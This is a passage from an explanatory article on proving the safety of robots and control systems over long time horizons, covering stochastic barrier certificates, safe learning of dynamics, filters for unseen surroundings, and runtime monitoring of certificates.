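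A designer who is unsure about a disturbance therefore can't simply choose a very large bound. Tang and Althoff similarly note that an overly conservative model can't give accurate verification results.

### Noise without a limit

Some models have no bound at all. Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve, makes large disturbances very unlikely but never impossible.

Suppose that every step carries a chance of failure of at least one in a million, whatever the state and action. At ten steps a second, a day has 864,000 steps, so the chance of surviving it is at most

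(1 − 0.000001)⁸⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 42%.

After a week it is at most 0.24%, and over infinite time it is zero.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, point out that the same happens to any system of the form

next state = g(state) + Gaussian noise

that has to stay in a bounded set. It leaves the set eventually with probability 1, so no correct method can certify a positive probability of staying inside for ever.

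But "eventually" can be a very long time. For example, a machine may have to stay within a certain distance of a centre line, with a controller that returns it to the centre at every step. If the limit is five standard deviations of the noise, the machine has a 61% chance of staying within it for a day. If the limit is ten standard deviations, the chance of any failure in a thousand years is below one in a hundred billion. This second machine is safe for practical purposes, although it has no infinite-horizon guarantee. However, that conclusion assumes the noise follows a bell curve, and nobody can collect enough data to check the curve's shape ten standard deviations from the centre.

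A hard guarantee is still possible with noise if the noise has a known bound and the actuators are strong enough to counter the worst case. The control-invariant sets described earlier handle disturbances this way. Without a known bound, a system can stay safe forever with probability 1 only in special cases, and researchers have made mistakes about which ones.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended the barrier condition to systems with continuously acting noise. It required the expected rate of change of the barrier function h to be at least −h, and stated a theorem that this condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that both the theorem and its proof are wrong.

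For example, a point wanders randomly along a line and must stay at positive positions x. If h = x and the controller does nothing, the expected rate of change of h is zero. This is at least −x for every positive x, so the condition holds. But the point still fails with probability 1, because with no preferred direction it eventually reaches every position on the line. The condition controls only the average movement, and the noise is as strong at the edge as elsewhere, so it can still push the point across.

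So and colleagues prove that a different kind of barrier, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, does give safety with probability 1. For the wandering point, a controller can achieve this by pushing it away from zero with a velocity of at least σ²/(2x), where σ is the strength of the noise. This minimum velocity grows without limit as x approaches zero. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise finds that control inputs must be unbounded at the edge.

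No real motor can deliver unlimited force. According to So and colleagues, whether the guarantee holds depends on how fast the ratio of the system's steady motion to its noise grows near the edge of the safe region. With a limited motor, that ratio can grow without limit only if the noise falls to zero at the edge.

### Bounding the chance of ever failing

When probability 1 is out of reach, a stochastic barrier certificate can still bound the chance of failure over infinite time. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

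- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its present value.

The third condition makes B a supermartingale, a quantity that doesn't rise on average. If the system starts in state x₀, it stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). The same reasoning shows that a gambler who starts with 10 cents, plays only fair or losing games and never goes into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a dollar. If the chance were higher, their average wealth would have risen.

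Suppose a robot stands x metres from a cliff. At each step it moves one metre away from the edge with probability 0.6 and one metre towards it with probability 0.4. The function B = (2/3)ˣ is a valid certificate. It equals 1 at the edge, and its expected next value is

0.6 × (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ.

From 20 m away, the chance of ever falling is therefore at most 0.03%.

The robot achieves this by moving further and further from the cliff. If there were a second cliff behind it, the robot would eventually fall off one of them, and B would have to be 1 everywhere. This kind of certificate is useful if the system has unlimited room or can reach a place where the noise no longer endangers it.

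Two of the certificate methods that Cao, Wang and colleagues compare have a hidden assumption that the system never leaves a given set under any disturbance. No bounded set meets this condition when the system has additive Gaussian noise. A designer with a small working area would therefore have to assume something that the noise makes impossible.

Another option is to let the expected value of B rise by a small amount c per step. The chance of failure within N steps is then at most B(x₀) + cN. With c = 10⁻⁸ and ten steps a second, cN is under 1% after a day but reaches 100% after about four months. This version suits a machine that engineers regularly stop and inspect.

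### Learning the model during operation

A learning agent can also estimate its own dynamics, but a safety guarantee then needs assumptions about what the unseen parts of those dynamics could look like. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, state theirs openly for a method with continuous states and actions:

- The dynamics and the cost have Lipschitz constants, and all policies are continuous.
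- Each step adds independent Gaussian noise of known variance.
- The designer already has at least one safe policy.
- The dynamics belong to a known family of smooth functions, and the designer knows a bound on how sharply they can vary. (Technically, they lie in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space with a bounded norm.)

ActSafe learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error range with each prediction. The last assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within these ranges at all times. ActSafe calculates the highest expected cost a policy could have under any dynamics within the ranges, and runs the policy only if that cost is within the budget. Among the policies that pass, it first picks those that lead to states where the model is least certain. Data from these states shrink the error ranges, so more policies meet the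 budget.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected total cost within the budget. They also bound the number of exploratory episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy among those the method can reach. The safety guarantee covers only the average cost over episodes of fixed length, so a single episode can still exceed the budget. The theorem is also hard to extend to long episodes, because doubling the length multiplies the required number of exploratory episodes by at least 64.

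On a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the model's average prediction did. The exact algorithm is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions, according to As and colleagues, so even these tests used an approximation.

The version for tasks with camera images replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and uses the differences between their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. The networks can all make the same wrong prediction, so the theorem doesn't cover this version. It also needed 200,000 initial steps during which the agent didn't have to be safe. Afterwards it violated the constraints much less than the methods it was compared with, but its reward was slightly lower on some tasks.

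The guarantee assumes a smoothness bound, which limits how sharply the dynamics can change. Data can't confirm this bound, because any finite set of measurements is also consistent with dynamics that change sharply between two measured points, such as at a patch of ice the robot hasn't driven over yet.

### Surroundings the robot hasn't seen

Even an exact model of the robot doesn't describe the parts of the environment the robot hasn't perceived yet. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot generally can't certify safety for unlimited time from the region it currently perceives unless it makes strong assumptions about the future environment. They therefore certify safety only over a finite horizon.

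The filter keeps a library of fallback policies, such as different ways to brake or swerve. At each step, it simulates all of them in parallel and keeps those that stay inside the perceived safe region for the whole horizon. Each remaining policy gives a barrier condition that allows a set of actions. The filter selects the policy with the largest set and returns the action in that set closest to the proposed one. If no policy qualifies, a separate emergency controller takes over.

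A fallback policy doesn't have to end in a safe state, and the next sensor update may reveal an obstacle just past the end of the simulation. The filter regains its infinite-horizon guarantee if the library contains fallback policies that lead to a known invariant set. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues leave these policies out of their main method because invariant sets are hard to construct while the constraints keep changing. They tested the filter on a wheeled robot among pedestrians and on a quadrotor among virtual moving obstacles, and its calculations took milliseconds on average.

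The guarantee depends on what the designer assumes about the areas the car cannot see. Suppose the car drives at night and its headlights reach 30 m. If nothing else moves, the car can treat everything beyond the light as a wall and always keep enough room to stop. This keeps the car safe indefinitely, but limits its speed to √(16 × 30), or about 22 m/s. In fog with 10 m of visibility, the limit is about 12.6 m/s. If hidden objects can move, stopping may not be enough, and the car needs a further assumption, such as the traffic rules behind legal safety.

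Derajić keeps the terminal safe set but builds it while the robot moves. A neural network, trained beforehand on Hamilton-Jacobi solutions, takes the robot's current observation and outputs a safety function for the surroundings. A planner can use this function to define its terminal safe set, or a filter can use it as a barrier function. Like the learned value function of Givens and colleagues, it can't label a detected obstacle as safe, but it can rate a state as safe when a collision has become unavoidable.

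In simulations and in experiments with ground and flying robots, the method avoided collisions better than purely geometric constraints, especially when plans were short. Its estimate of where a plan can safely end is better than none, but proving safety over an infinite horizon would require a bound on the network's error.

Both approaches also assume that the sensors are right about what is there. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues guarantee safety only if the region perceived as safe really is safe. Neither method accounts for obstacles that the sensors miss.

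### Checking the certificate during operation

Assumptions that were true at the start can become false later, for example when a road ices over. A monitor can look for signs of this while the machine runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the third condition of the stochastic certificate, that B doesn't rise on average.

The monitor bets against the certificate. It starts with a score of M = 1. Before each step it chooses a stake λ, based only on what it has observed so far, and after the step it updates

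M ← M × (1 + λ × (new B − old B)).

The score M grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls. The stake is always between 0 and 1/B, so M can't become negative. If the certificate is valid, M doesn't grow on average, and by the gambler's argument the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20, and a valid certificate triggers a false alarm in at most 5% of episodes, however long they last.

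This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a bad certificate, or detect it in time. An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean danger. In one test, a new disturbance invalidated the certificate and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but no run became unsafe.

In a more realistic test, a neural network controlled a robot arm from camera images and instructions, and the arm had to stay inside a box-shaped workspace. Cao, Wu and colleagues introduced faults, such as rotating the network's movement commands or pushing the arm with a constant force. An alarm locked the arm's joints. The researchers used α = 10% and tried three thresholds, two of which changed during the episode.

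| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per episode | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% |
| Low at first, then rising | 27% | 10.6% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| High at first, then falling | 10% | 36.1% |

The lowest threshold prevented most exits but gave a weaker limit on false alarms. Some arms still left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Stopping also didn't help the arm complete its task, and only 5.6% of the faulty runs did so.

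The monitor needs no model of the dynamics and took less than half a millisecond per step. But it can only report that an assumption has probably failed, and the machine then needs a response that doesn't depend on that assumption. An arm above a table can lock its joints, but a car on an icy highway has no equally simple response, because its backup plan depends on the same assumption about braking as the failed proof.
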